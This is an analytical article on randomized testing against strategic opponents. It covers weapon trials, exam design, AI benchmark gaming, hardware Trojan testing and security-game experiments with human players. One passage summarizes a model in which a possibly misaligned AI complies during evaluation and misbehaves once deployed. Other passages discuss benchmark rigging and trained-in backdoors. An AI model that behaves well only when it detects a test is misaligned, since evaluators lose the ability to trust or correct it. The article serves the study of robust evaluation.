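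Suppose a developer knows a library of 100 scenarios. The weapon at first fails in all of them, and the developer can prepare it for 20. The tester runs five trials and rejects the weapon if it fails any of them. If the five scenarios are fixed and known, the developer prepares for them and the weapon is certain to pass. If the tester draws five uniformly at random, there are 75,287,520 possible sets, and 15,504 of them contain only scenarios the developer prepared for. The weapon then has about a 1 in 4,856 chance of passing.

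The chance is this low because the weapon still fails in 80 scenarios. A weapon good enough to reach formal trials would probably work in most scenarios in the library.

| Scenarios in which the weapon works | Chance of passing five trials drawn uniformly |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% |
| 50 | 2.8% |
| 70 | 16% |
| 90 | 58% |
| 95 | 77% |

If the weapon works in 70 scenarios from the start and the developer prepares it for 20 more, it fails in only ten and will probably pass. The tester would need 20 trials to have a better than 90 percent chance of running at least one of those ten. When preparation is limited, choosing scenarios at random is therefore very effective against a poor weapon but much less effective against one with a few remaining weaknesses, even if trials always detect failures in the scenarios they run.

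### Making every preparation equally useful

When some weaknesses matter more than others, drawing test scenarios uniformly is no longer best. Take the five scenarios with losses of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 again, but suppose that all five weaknesses are present. The tester can run two trials, which never miss an unconcealed weakness, and the developer loses points equal to the scenario's loss for each failure. The developer can conceal one weakness, for instance by tuning the weapon to the exact conditions on the test range, so that it passes there but still fails in battle.

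If the tester always runs scenarios 1 and 2, the developer conceals the weakness in scenario 1, and the trials reveal only the loss of 8 in scenario 2. Drawing two scenarios uniformly at random also reveals 8 on average. The best plan runs the first three scenarios with probabilities of 0.51, 0.64 and 0.85, never runs the other two, and reveals 10.2 on average. Under this plan, the developer expects to lose 5.1 points in each of the first three scenarios, so concealing the weakness in any one of them saves the same amount.

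The tester covers scenario 3 most, although its weakness does the least harm of the three. In the allocation game, the tester covered the worst scenario most to discourage an enemy from relying on it. Here, extra coverage of the worst scenario would mainly help the developer see which weakness to conceal.

Li and Conitzer proved that for their exams it makes no difference whether the examinee knows the probabilities. An examinee may care much more or much less about the result than the tester does, but both measure it by the same points. Multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant does not change that player's choices, so the tester can rescale the payoffs to make the game zero-sum. This holds even though the examinee prepares for many questions at once. If the examinee prepares badly, the tester's result can only improve.

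### Calculating the plan

For a scored test, the tester needs only the coverage of each question. The linear program has one condition for every set of answers an examinee might memorize. These are too many to write out, but the tester can check them all quickly by finding the examinee's best choice under the proposed coverages. That choice is to memorize the answers to the hard questions with the highest products of points and coverage. If the program doesn't yet include the condition for that set, the tester adds it and solves again. Li and Conitzer's program typically took a few seconds or less with 100 questions, 500 types of examinee, 15 questions on the test and up to 15 answers memorized.

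A binary test is harder because one failure has the same effect as five. The tester has to consider whole tests, so the linear program has an unknown for each possible list and a condition for each possible set of preparations by each type. In the 100-scenario case, that means about 75 million unknowns and, for a single type of developer, more than 10²⁰ conditions. (Symmetry gives the answer there without solving the program, but not when the scenarios differ.)

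Li and Conitzer proved that the binary problem is NP-hard even if examinees cannot memorize anything and each type finds only two questions hard. In that case, the tester must find a small set of questions that includes at least one hard question for every type, which is a known problem. They also proved that the binary problem is hard, in a closely related sense, when the test has two questions and only two types can memorize answers, though those types may memorize many.

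The problem becomes easy again when the test has only one question. There is always a best plan in which the tester chooses a set of questions and draws one from it, each with equal probability. Questions that are hard for many types of examinee are good candidates for the set, but the tester cannot always ask the best one, because every examinee would memorize its answer. A weapons tester who could run only one live trial would therefore need to decide which scenarios to include in the set, but not a separate probability for each.

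### How much the calculation gains over a uniform draw

Li and Conitzer also compared their plans with simpler ones on computer-generated exams. A plan that assumed nobody memorized anything did many times worse than the best plan. Drawing questions uniformly at random did fairly well when each type of test-taker's hard questions were chosen at random, but badly when the same questions were hardest for every type.

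The plotted results for scored tests show how large the difference was. With 30 questions in the pool, 100 types, up to three answers memorized and one to three questions on the test, the best plan revealed less than about 10 percent more than a uniform draw when the hard questions were random. When the questions had a common order of difficulty, it revealed roughly 400 to 500 percent more. (The corresponding ratios for binary tests are difficult to interpret, because the paper defines the tester's payoff in those tests as zero or negative.)

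The way the researchers generated the exams explains most of this gap. No type found more than six questions hard. When the computer picked each type's hard questions at random, each question was hard for about 13 of the 100 types, so one question was nearly as useful as another. When all types shared the same order of difficulty, the first question was hard for every type and questions 7 to 30 were hard for none. A uniform draw then took 80 percent of the test from those 24 useless questions.

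A tester who drew uniformly from the six hardest questions would have revealed five times as much as one who drew from all 30, a gain of 400 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which questions could expose a weakness, and much less from adjusting the probabilities among them. A weapons tester may know that a sensor that fails in light fog will also fail in dense fog, and can therefore leave out easy conditions. But conditions that a person finds easy are not always easy for a machine-learning component, so the tester may leave out the wrong scenarios.

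Li and Conitzer assume that the tester has detailed statistics on the types of test-taker, including what each type finds hard and how much it can memorize. An exam board might get these statistics from thousands of past examinees. A weapons tester usually has one developer and one design, so it would have to guess at the range of possible weaknesses.

### When preparation improves the weapon

A developer who prepares a weapon for fog may have made it work in fog, which is what the tester wants, whereas an examinee who memorizes an answer has learned little. The result of the five-scenario example depends on whether the developer conceals a weakness or repairs it. The table gives the loss remaining after the trials, assuming engineers repair every weakness the trials reveal.

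| Plan | Loss remaining if the developer conceals one weakness | Loss remaining if the developer repairs one weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Run scenarios 1 and 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Two scenarios uniformly at random | 22 | 12 |
| Coverages of 0.51, 0.64 and 0.85 | 19.8 | 9.8 |

The remaining loss is 9.8 if the developer breaks a tie in the tester's favor by repairing the weakness in scenario 1. If the developer repaired the one in scenario 3 instead, the loss would be 13.8, which is worse than under the fixed plan. As before, the tester can remove the tie by announcing slightly different coverages, such as 0.52, 0.63 and 0.85, which leave a loss of 9.9.

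*Catcher-Evader Games* (Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2016) describes a wider class of games that can include this effect. Each player's payoff includes a benefit that depends only on the other player's choice, such as the tester's benefit when the developer makes a useful repair. When neither player sees the other's plan, both can ignore this benefit because neither can influence the other's choice, but a leader who commits openly must account for it.

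Their class also covers scored tests in which the tester and the examinee value questions differently, which is likely with weapons. A contract might deduct one point for any failed trial, however much harm the weakness would do in battle. If the developer in the example can conceal one weakness, the tester should then give the first three scenarios a coverage of about two thirds each, with slightly more for scenario 3. The developer conceals the weakness in scenario 3, and the trials reveal almost 12 instead of 10.2. The tester gains because the developer now protects points rather than hiding the greatest harm. But rescaling no longer makes the game zero-sum, and Li and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard for the class as a whole. It remains easy if there is only one type of developer and it prepares for only one scenario.

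Preparing for one scenario may also help in others. Suppose the 100 scenarios form 20 groups of five similar ones, and preparing for any scenario in a group makes the weapon work in all five. If the developer knows that the test will use five particular scenarios, each from a different group, it has reason to prepare for those five, which makes the weapon work in 25. Under a uniform draw, the developer could use its 20 preparations on one scenario in each group and make the weapon work in all 100. If each preparation helps only in the scenario it targets, the same preparations make the weapon work in five scenarios under the known list and 20 under the uniform draw.

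*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models this kind of overlap for AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. The benchmark's designer leads by publishing a weight for each task, and a laboratory responds by dividing its effort among activities such as collecting training data. One activity can improve performance on several tasks. The designer maximizes the social value of the improvements minus the laboratory's costs, which include the risk it bears from an uncertain score. Weights and coverages have the same effect on a developer's average score, so a weapons tester could use a similar calculation to steer effort toward useful work. But randomly drawn trials would make the score less certain, and a cautious contractor might charge more to bear that risk.

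Some forms of randomizing do not discourage manipulation. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025), a test-taker may exploit the classification rules to look better than they are, and the examiner never gains from randomizing the order of the tests. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Ederer and colleagues, in which randomizing over payment schemes can deter people from neglecting valuable tasks that are hard to measure. Shuffling a known list of weapon trials would likewise do little to stop a developer from preparing for all of them.

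### Later models of AI benchmarks

Most of the related work found since 2017 concerns developers who train a language model on the tasks in a benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, then calculates the smallest number of datasets a developer must train on to put a chosen model first. No efficient method can solve every such problem, but the paper finds exact answers for particular benchmarks. A weapons tester could similarly calculate how many scenarios on a fixed list a developer must prepare for to pass. If only a few were enough, the tester would have more reason to choose scenarios at random.

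Keeping some test items private is another way to limit preparation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates 13 benchmarks under five arrangements, including one with only public items and one that mixes public, partly private and private benchmarks. Private items reduced the effects of gaming on some benchmarks more than on others. On the benchmark for following instructions, the measured gap widened in every simulated run. A private set can weight abilities differently from the public set, and so reward developers for strengths the benchmark was not meant to measure. Secret trials of weapons could have the same fault if, for example, most of them happened to test night vision.

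*Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of English and French language models, includes a game in which developers can be caught training on benchmark data. Each developer chooses what share of its training to base on that data. A larger share raises its score relative to its rivals' but also raises its expenses, weakens the model's general abilities and makes detection more likely. A rival's choice lowers the developer's relative score by the same amount whatever the developer does, so it does not change the developer's best choice. If the chance of detection rises in proportion to the share, the developer either avoids benchmark data or uses nothing else, depending on whether the gain in relative score outweighs the combined expense, loss of general ability and risk of detection. A weapons tester could add a similar penalty by comparing results on published scenarios with results on new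 ones and treating a large gap as a sign of narrow preparation.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models competing developers with different strengths who invest in several abilities. In this model, a common evaluation can draw their investments toward the same abilities, although earlier work had found that competition can encourage developers to differ. If several companies competed for a weapon contract on a fixed list of trials, buying from two of them might therefore give little protection against a weakness that the trials don't test.

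The system under test may itself adapt. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy another. The AI gains 1 if it takes its preferred action after deployment. The evaluator gains 1 if the deployed AI complies and loses 1 if it does not. Both get 0 if the evaluator does not deploy. An AI that can recognize the test complies during it and misbehaves once deployed, gaining 1.

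If the AI cannot tell the test from deployment, it has to misbehave with the same probability q in both. When the evaluator deploys it only if it complies in the test, the AI's expected gain is q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.25 when q is one half. With five tests, the maximum falls to 0.07. These figures hold only if the AI cannot recognize any of the tests, but instruments, safety markings or repeated terrain on a weapons range could each reveal one.

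## Computed models in which a saboteur or attacker hides a flaw

A saboteur can put a flaw where the tester is unlikely to check. The closest published models concern *hardware Trojans*, malicious changes to a chip that stay inactive until preset conditions occur. Many governments and companies buy chips from foreign foundries, and a military aircraft may contain hundreds or thousands of chips.

Ordinary chip testing looks for accidental faults. Electronic Design's *Simulation for strategic hardware Trojans testing* gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Three of the four possible input combinations are enough to reveal any fault in which one connection is stuck at 0 or 1, so an efficient tester leaves out the fourth, in which both inputs are 0. An XNOR gate matches an AND gate on the three tested combinations and gives the wrong output only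 on the fourth. A saboteur who knew the test could therefore replace the AND gate with an XNOR gate and pass.

### The manufacturer and the tester

Much of the work on Trojan testing comes from the United States Air Force. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Survivability Through Optimizing Resilient Mechanisms (STORM)* (2017) summarizes the basic game, which dates from 2014. A malicious manufacturer inserts one Trojan into a chip, and the buyer lacks the resources to test for every type.

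*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) models a zero-sum game between a manufacturer who inserts a Trojan and a tester who looks for it. The tester loses Vᵢ when a Trojan of type i goes undetected. If the tester checks for the right type, the check always finds the Trojan and the manufacturer pays the tester a fine, F. The manufacturer's expected gain from inserting type i is therefore (1 − cᵢ)Vᵢ − cᵢF, where cᵢ is the probability that the tester checks for that type. Without the fine, this is the same as the allocation game, with types of Trojan in place of scenarios. Njilla (2020) uses a similar game for counterfeit parts.

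The smallest case has two types of Trojan and one check. Brahma, Njilla and Nan use damages of 20 and 40 and a fine of 100 in *Game Theoretic Hardware Trojan Testing under Cost Considerations*. Before the cost of testing is counted, the manufacturer expects to gain 20 − 120c₁ from type 1 and 40 − 140c₂ from type 2, where c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that the tester checks for each type. The tester makes these gains equal by setting c₁ to 0.46 and c₂ to 0.54, so the manufacturer loses 35.4 on average with either Trojan. The manufacturer chooses type 1 with probability 0.54, which leaves the tester no reason to prefer either check.

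| Fine | Probability of checking for type 1 | Probability of checking for type 2 | Manufacturer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 13.3 |
| 28.3 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.54 | −35.4 |

As the fine grows, it outweighs the difference in damage between the two types, and the tester's probabilities move toward one half each.

### Penalties and deterrence

In this game the manufacturer must insert a Trojan even when it expects to lose. A real manufacturer could choose not to insert one, and would have reason not to if the coverage of every type i exceeded Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + F). In the two-type case, one check provides that much coverage once the fine F exceeds 28.3.

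Saad and colleagues' main example has four types of flaw, with damages of 1, 2, 4 and 12. The fine needed to deter an attacker falls quickly as the tester checks for more types at a time.

| Types the tester can check for | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 |

The Air Force Research Laboratory likewise concluded that fines and a minimum number of checks can deter manufacturers, including irrational ones. Saad and colleagues also solved the game for players who overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. When both sides misjudged probabilities moderately in this way, the tester concentrated too much on the most damaging types, and the fine at which the tester broke even rose from about 3 to about 4. Saad and colleagues assumed this distortion and did not observe it in chip makers or testers.

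A fine deters only someone who expects to pay it. If investigators can trace only one detected Trojan in four to its maker, the fine has to be four times as large to have the same effect as it would if every Trojan were traced. A contractor that wants more government work has a lot to lose if it is caught, but a foreign intelligence service that has bribed one of the contractor's engineers may lose almost nothing.

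### Costs and repeated checks

Brahma, Njilla and Nan add testing costs to the two-type case, with checks costing 10 for type 1 and 20 for type 2. The tester's probabilities stay the same, and the manufacturer's probability of choosing type 1 falls from 0.54 to 0.50. This odd result follows from the zero-sum assumption, under which the manufacturer gains whatever the tester spends. That gain is the same whichever Trojan the manufacturer inserts, so it does not affect which one the manufacturer prefers.

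According to Brahma and colleagues, the tester should always run a check if each check costs less than the fine plus the damage it would prevent. This condition is too weak, because the tester may check for the wrong type of Trojan. Suppose each check costs 100, which is less than the fine plus the prevented damage (120 or 140). A tester who always ran one check would pay 100 every time but find the Trojan only about half the time, for an expected loss of 64.6. Checking for type 2 one time in seven and otherwise running no check would reduce the expected loss to 34.3.

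The second model limits average spending and allows the manufacturer to insert nothing. If a clean chip is worth 20 to the buyer, the tester can deter the manufacturer by checking for type 1 slightly more than one third of the time and for type 2 slightly more than three sevenths of the time. This costs about 12 per chip, compared with 30 for running both checks on every chip. Probabilities of one sixth and two sevenths would be enough against a manufacturer that cared only about its own gains and fines. They must be higher here because the game is zero-sum, so the manufacturer also loses when the buyer gets a good chip.

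A related paper by Brahma, Nan and Njilla, *Strategic Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types*, groups Trojans into classes and lets the tester run up to K checks in turn on the same chip, without repeating a check that has found nothing. If class i contains Nᵢ types and the tester picks that class with probability pᵢ each time, the chance of finding a Trojan from it is Kpᵢ/Nᵢ. Doubling the number of checks doubles this chance until detection is certain, whereas each repeat of a trial that can miss a flaw adds less than the one before.

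Brahma and colleagues overstate how many checks it takes to deter a manufacturer from inserting a Trojan. They find that the tester needs enough checks to cover every type of Trojan, but their payoff formula for repeated checks credits the tester with the fine even when the manufacturer hasn't inserted one. One of their single-check examples has two classes of three types each, with damages of 3 and 2 and a fine of 25. Their condition would require at least six checks. With the error corrected, one check is enough to deter a manufacturer whose payoff from leaving the chip alone is zero.

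### When commitment matters

All of these models solve for a Nash equilibrium. Because they are zero-sum, a Stackelberg solution would give the tester the same guaranteed loss. The choice between the two solutions matters when tests cost the tester money but the saboteur gains nothing from it.

Suppose the only type of Trojan does damage of 20. A check costs the tester 10 and always finds the Trojan, in which case the manufacturer pays a fine of 100 to the government. If the manufacturer never inserted the Trojan, the tester would stop checking, and the manufacturer could then insert it without being caught. In the Nash equilibrium, the manufacturer inserts the Trojan half the time, the tester checks one time in six, and the tester's expected loss is 10. A tester who commits to checking slightly more than one time in six deters the manufacturer and loses only the cost of the checks, which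 averages about 1.7.

The tester gets this benefit only if the manufacturer knows about the commitment and believes it. *Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021) uses the same order of play in a Stackelberg game about internet-connected devices. The defender decides how often to check the devices for tampering, and the attacker then chooses which to attack.

### Measured detection rates

Graf (2016) argues that a game of this kind is useful only if it has an accurate economic model of both players. Researchers later built a more detailed model for programmable chips. They tested five methods of checking a design on 57 altered circuits in six categories and on six unaltered circuits. They used the share of altered circuits that a method caught in each category as its detection probability for that category. They estimated the players' costs from labor hours, software licenses and the market value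 of the product. The game is not zero-sum, because a saboteur may gain much less than the victim loses. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium.

The most accurate method caught about 96 percent of the altered circuits and raised no false alarms, but it missed every circuit in one category. In the game for a consumer product, the saboteur therefore uses that category almost every time, and the tester never uses the most accurate method. The tester instead divides its effort between two methods that have worse overall records but sometimes catch circuits in that category. Adding the most accurate method to either of these would raise the overall detection rate to 98 percent, but it would add cost and almost no protection against this saboteur.

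A weapons tester could make the same mistake with a simulator that finds 96 percent of known faults. That average is a poor guide to the simulator's performance against a saboteur who can choose from the other 4 percent. The measurements came from real tools and circuits, but nobody observed a saboteur making this choice.

### Searching an operating system for vulnerabilities

*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies a Bayesian Stackelberg game to the search for flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The leader is an AI system that divides a budget of analysis time among parts of the kernel and among several tools. The follower is an attacker who picks the most rewarding route through the remaining weaknesses. The leader assigns probabilities to the attacker being a well-resourced group, an opportunist or an insider. After each round, it uses the tools' results to update its estimates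 of where the flaws are, then solves the game again.

The main experiment used 847 vulnerabilities from 2019 to 2025 that were already public. The system and its competitors searched for them in older versions of five parts of the kernel. Mishra reports findings per unit of budget, giving more weight to severe flaws, but does not state the total budget.

| Method | Weighted findings per unit of budget | Hours to first finding | False alarms reaching human reviewers |
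|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort on every file | 0.31 | 14.2 | 42.7% |
| More effort on files that change often | 0.39 | 11.8 | 38.2% |
| Automated trial inputs only | 0.42 | 8.4 | 31.4% |
| Analysis of the code without running it | 0.59 | 9.7 | 47.3% |
| Several AI agents without the game | 0.81 | 5.1 | 24.6% |
| Full system | 1.13 | 3.2 | 15.1% |

A seventh version, which included the game but did not look for similar flaws elsewhere after each discovery, scored 1.02. Mishra presents the figures in the table as measurements from replaying old vulnerabilities. The attacker exists only in the calculation, so the reported 68 percent reduction in the attacker's payoff is a modeled result. Mishra also describes a live search of recent kernel versions but gives no count of what it found.

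The full system found 40 percent more per unit of budget than the AI agents without the game, but it differed from them in several ways. In a more direct comparison, replacing only the Stackelberg calculation with a standard rule that balances promising targets against unexplored ones lowered the score from 1.13 to 0.89. The score fell further, to 0.78, when the system stopped updating its estimates of where the flaws were.

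Even the more direct comparison does not show that the game helps against an opponent who responds to the search. The known vulnerabilities were neutral failures, because nobody moved them when the search plan changed. The calculation may have done well because it directed effort toward flaws that would be damaging and easy to reach. The vulnerabilities were public, so the AI model may also have seen some of them in its training data, but that would also have helped the agents that did not use the game.

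The system also splits its analysis time among targets, which a tester cannot do with a live trial.

Mishra also gives an upper bound on how much the system loses while it learns how attackers behave. If the formula's unstated constant is 1, then for 500 files and three classes of flaw, the bound on average loss per round falls below 1 only after about 5 million rounds. That would take about a century at one round every ten minutes, a rate Mishra considers feasible. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the average loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound adds no information until then.

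### Where the payoffs came from

| Model | Equilibrium | Source of the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Saad and colleagues | Nash | Chosen for illustration |
| Brahma and colleagues on costs | Nash | Chosen for illustration |
| Brahma and colleagues on repeated checks | Nash | Chosen for illustration |
| Experiment on programmable chips | Nash | Measured detection rates, estimated costs |
| Mishra | Stackelberg | Severity scores, records of past defects and estimated tool accuracy |

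Saad and colleagues state that no data on the Trojan game existed when they chose their numbers. Their four-type example shows how much the choice can matter. With a fine of 8 and two checks, the tester's best plan is to check for the four types with probabilities 0.35, 0.42, 0.52 and 0.71, and the manufacturer expects to lose 2.2 by inserting a Trojan. If the most damaging Trojan actually did damage of 24 instead of 12, a manufacturer who knew this could expect to gain 1.3 from inserting it, while the tester would still believe that the plan deterred sabotage.

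A mistake about the fine can do similar harm. If the saboteur will never pay one, the best coverages are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tester's guaranteed loss is 1.2. A tester who wrongly assumes a fine of 8 covers the most damaging type at only 0.71 and can expect to lose 3.5. A tester unsure whether a saboteur would face any penalty may therefore do better by assuming none.

In the experiment on programmable chips, changing some estimates reversed the result. The saboteur would usually leave the design alone if the most accurate method caught more than about 83 percent of the Trojans in the category it missed, or if inserting such a Trojan cost about $370,000 instead of the estimated $80,000. But only two of the 57 altered circuits belonged to that category, so the measured detection rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A tester would need many more examples to know whether a method's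 detection rate was above 83 percent.

Mishra tested the system with parts missing but reported no test of different payoff estimates. The estimates of how often each tool detects a flaw also need recalibrating for every version of the kernel. A weapons tester would have to do something similar after each major software update.

### From components to the whole weapon

The case for randomizing is stronger for an autonomous weapon's components than for live trials of the whole weapon. A buyer can list known types of Trojan and choose a new set of checks for every delivery. Suppose a saboteur alters the same chip in every weapon of a production run, and each weapon has a 5 percent chance of receiving a check that would reveal the change. After 60 weapons, the tester has about a 95 percent chance of having found it. A program with one short series of live trials does not have this repetition.

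The models also assume that the tester knows what kinds of flaw are possible. A *backdoor*, a flaw that a saboteur has trained into a recognition model, may not match anything on a list of chip Trojans or software vulnerabilities, so checks of the chips and the operating system could miss it. Those checks also would not reveal an ordinary weakness, such as mistaking a bus for a tank in fog.

A tester weighing component checks against live trials in one plan would need to know how often a flaw in each component makes the weapon fail in each scenario, and how much harm that failure would do. None of these studies measured either.

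## Experiments with human opponents and field use of randomized coverage

The calculations so far assume that the follower finds and plays the best response. Researchers have tested that assumption by paying people to attack simulated targets, and several agencies have used the same kind of model to schedule real patrols.

### A game with eight gates

Many of the experiments use an online game called "The Guards and the Treasures", which researchers modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Three guards protect eight gates. For each gate, the player sees the probability that it has a guard (its coverage), the points won by attacking it if it is unguarded (the reward), and the points lost if it is guarded (the penalty). In one example, gate 1 has a coverage of 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so attacking it earns 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51 points on average.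 A perfectly rational player would calculate this average for all eight gates and attack the gate where it is highest.

Many players pick something else. *Quantal response* is a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. If Uᵢ is the follower's expected payoff from option i, the probability of choosing that option is

qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂) + … + e^(λUₙ))

The number λ measures how closely the follower keeps to the best response. At λ = 0 the follower chooses at random, and when λ is large the follower almost always takes the best option. At λ = 0.76, which researchers estimated from one set of players, a player is about twice as likely to choose an option as one worth a point less. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ can be interpreted only with the payoff units.

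A plan that steers the follower toward one choice can fail if the follower is even slightly careless. In the earlier example of a developer who leaves one fault unrepaired, the tester shifted the coverages a little so that the developer's only best response was to leave the least harmful fault, in scenario 5. But leaving that fault was worth only 0.05 more to the developer than leaving any other. With λ = 20, the developer leaves it 40 percent of the time and each of the other four 15 percent. The table gives the tester's expected loss.

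| Plan | Developer never errs | λ = 20 | Developer chooses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for this developer | 1.28 | 2.98 | 3.56 |
| Zero-sum plan | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.89 |

The zero-sum plan is less sensitive because it never depended on the developer's preferences.

### Plans made for imperfect opponents

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) tested BRQR, a plan that is the guards' best response to a player who follows the quantal response formula. They recruited players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents plus a cent for each point. The main experiment used seven payoff structures, each a different set of rewards and penalties for the eight gates. Between 80 and 91 people played each game, and nobody learned the results until the end. The researchers then used the gates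 people had chosen to calculate how well each plan would do on average.

BRQR did better than the plan for a perfectly rational player in six of the seven structures, and better than the *maximin* plan in all seven. The maximin plan assumes that the player will always attack where the guards would suffer most, much as the zero-sum plan does for a tester. However, maximin generally had the best result against the single most damaging player, and the perfect-rationality plan had one of the worst. A tester who cares more about the worst opponent than the average one could therefore take these results as support for maximin.

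In a smaller experiment with 80 people, Yang and colleagues found that players were drawn to the gate with the least coverage. More than 10 percent chose it in two structures where BRQR had left it exposed and a successful attack there would heavily penalize the guards. None chose it after the researchers revised the plan to allow for this attraction. A tester who gives a scenario no trials, as the Stackelberg plan does with scenario 5, should expect some opponents to choose it just because it is untested.

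Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced MATCH, a method designed to avoid fitting λ, which is a weak point of BRQR. MATCH limits what the guards can lose when a player departs from the best response. In the version they tested, if a player gives up half a point by choosing a worse gate, the guards lose at most half a point more than planned. The experiments involved 363 people, 8,823 games and 104 payoff structures, of which 100 were new. MATCH did better in 42 of the new structures and BRQR in 6, with no clear difference in the rest. People's choices were inconsistent with BRQR's predictions in 83 of the 100.

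Pita and colleagues then took 15 of the structures in which MATCH had won and fitted BRQR's λ separately to each. With 41 new players, MATCH was still better in eight, and the results for the other seven were inconclusive. Because the researchers tested only structures where MATCH had already won, the result is weak evidence of how BRQR would do with a fitted λ in general.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered by changing what players were supposed to be weighing. Their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), replaces the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum:

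Ûᵢ = −9.85cᵢ + 0.37Gᵢ − 0.15Pᵢ

Here cᵢ is the coverage of gate i, Gᵢ the reward and Pᵢ the size of the penalty. The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten games. According to the formula, raising a gate's coverage by 0.1 deters players as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points. The formula adds the probability to the payoffs, whereas a rational player would multiply them. Even so, it was consistent with people's choices in 51 percent of the test structures, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response.

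Nguyen and colleagues also ran the game with 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played closer to perfect rationality than the online players did, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. They still departed from it often enough for the SUQR plan to beat the perfect-rationality plan in all 22 structures, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. The table counts only significant differences, and its first two rows use Yang and colleagues' fitted λ of 0.55.

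| First plan and second plan | Players | Payoff structures | First better | No clear difference | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRQR and perfect rationality | Online | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| BRQR and maximin | Online | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| MATCH and BRQR | Online | 100 | 42 | 52 | 6 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Online | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR and MATCH | Experts | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| SUQR and perfect rationality | Experts | 22 | 19 | 3 | 0 |

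MATCH did better after the researchers gave it the SUQR formula and tuned its limit on losses, though it lost to the SUQR plan in five structures and beat it in three. In a larger game with 24 gates and nine guards, the SUQR plan beat the original MATCH 8 to 3 with the old weights and 11 to 1 after the researchers estimated new weights.

These scores exaggerate how much the choice of plan usually matters, because Nguyen and colleagues picked structures in which the plans differed. Both they and Pita and colleagues also discarded players who missed an obviously best gate in a practice question, which made the remaining players look more rational. Players could choose only from the same eight gates, whereas the Marines who somersaulted past DARPA's sensor did something its developers had not anticipated.

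When the enemy's gain is the tester's loss, modeling the enemy's mistakes may help very little. In the original five-scenario example, the ordinary Stackelberg plan loses 3.01 on average against a follower with λ = 0.76. This is slightly less than its guaranteed maximum of 3.12, because the follower picks scenario 5 about one time in ten. The best plan for λ = 0.76 has coverages of 0.72, 0.64, 0.48, 0.15 and 0 and loses 2.97, which is 0.04 less than the ordinary plan. But if the follower makes no mistakes, that plan loses 3.38, which is 0.26 more than the ordinary plan would lose.

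### Opponents who see part of the schedule

Players in the experiments above could read the exact coverage on the screen, but real opponents may have seen only a few patrols or none. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) gave players either no observations, five observations, twenty observations, or the exact probabilities. Each observation showed which three of eight doors the guards occupied in one round. Across the experiments, 218 people played 2,960 games with four payoff structures. In the main experiment, engineering students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point, and 40 students played each game.

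COBRA, the method being tested, protects the guards against any choice worth nearly as much to the player as the best one, which in the experiments meant within 2.5 points. It also assumes *anchoring*, a tendency to start from the belief that all options are equally likely and move only part of the way toward the evidence. With three guards and eight doors, the player starts by believing that every door has a coverage of 0.375. A player who moves halfway toward the evidence will think that a door with a true coverage of 0.6 has a coverage of about 0.49.

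When players in the first structure were shown the exact probabilities, one version of COBRA averaged −0.33 points for the guards, while the perfect-rationality plan averaged −2.19. When players had no observations, COBRA did significantly better than that plan in three of the four structures. In the fourth, which was zero-sum, the standard version of COBRA was identical to the perfect-rationality plan when players had seen twenty rounds or knew the probabilities. With five observations, it did significantly better even in the zero-sum structure.

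In the third structure, the perfect-rationality plan did significantly better than every other plan, including COBRA's, when players knew the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues later found settings for COBRA that reversed this result, but they chose them after seeing the first results. They were also surprised that, in two structures, the best version of COBRA with twenty or unlimited observations still assumed a good deal of anchoring. People seem to lean toward treating the options as equally likely even when they can see the true probabilities.

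Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem about keeping the probabilities secret assumes that an attacker who cannot see them still plays an equilibrium strategy. The players in Pita and colleagues' experiments had no way of knowing the probabilities and relied on a guess, and a plan that anticipated the guess did better. A weapons tester could likewise try to anticipate which tests an uninformed developer would expect, though a wrong prediction would leave the other scenarios exposed.

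Researchers can also calculate which kind of mistaken opponent does the most harm. In August 2026, Rahman and colleagues varied λ in their model of a computer network defended with decoys. In the version with eight machines, the defender's best achievable payoff was −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker and −47.34 against a nearly random one with λ = 0.1. The lowest was −51.19, at λ of about 0.5, so the most damaging attacker in this family of games was a moderately confused one. One explanation consistent with their model is that such an attacker is still drawn to valuable targets but is hard to steer toward the ones the defender would prefer. A confused attacker can do more harm than a perfectly rational one only because the game is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes always help the defender.

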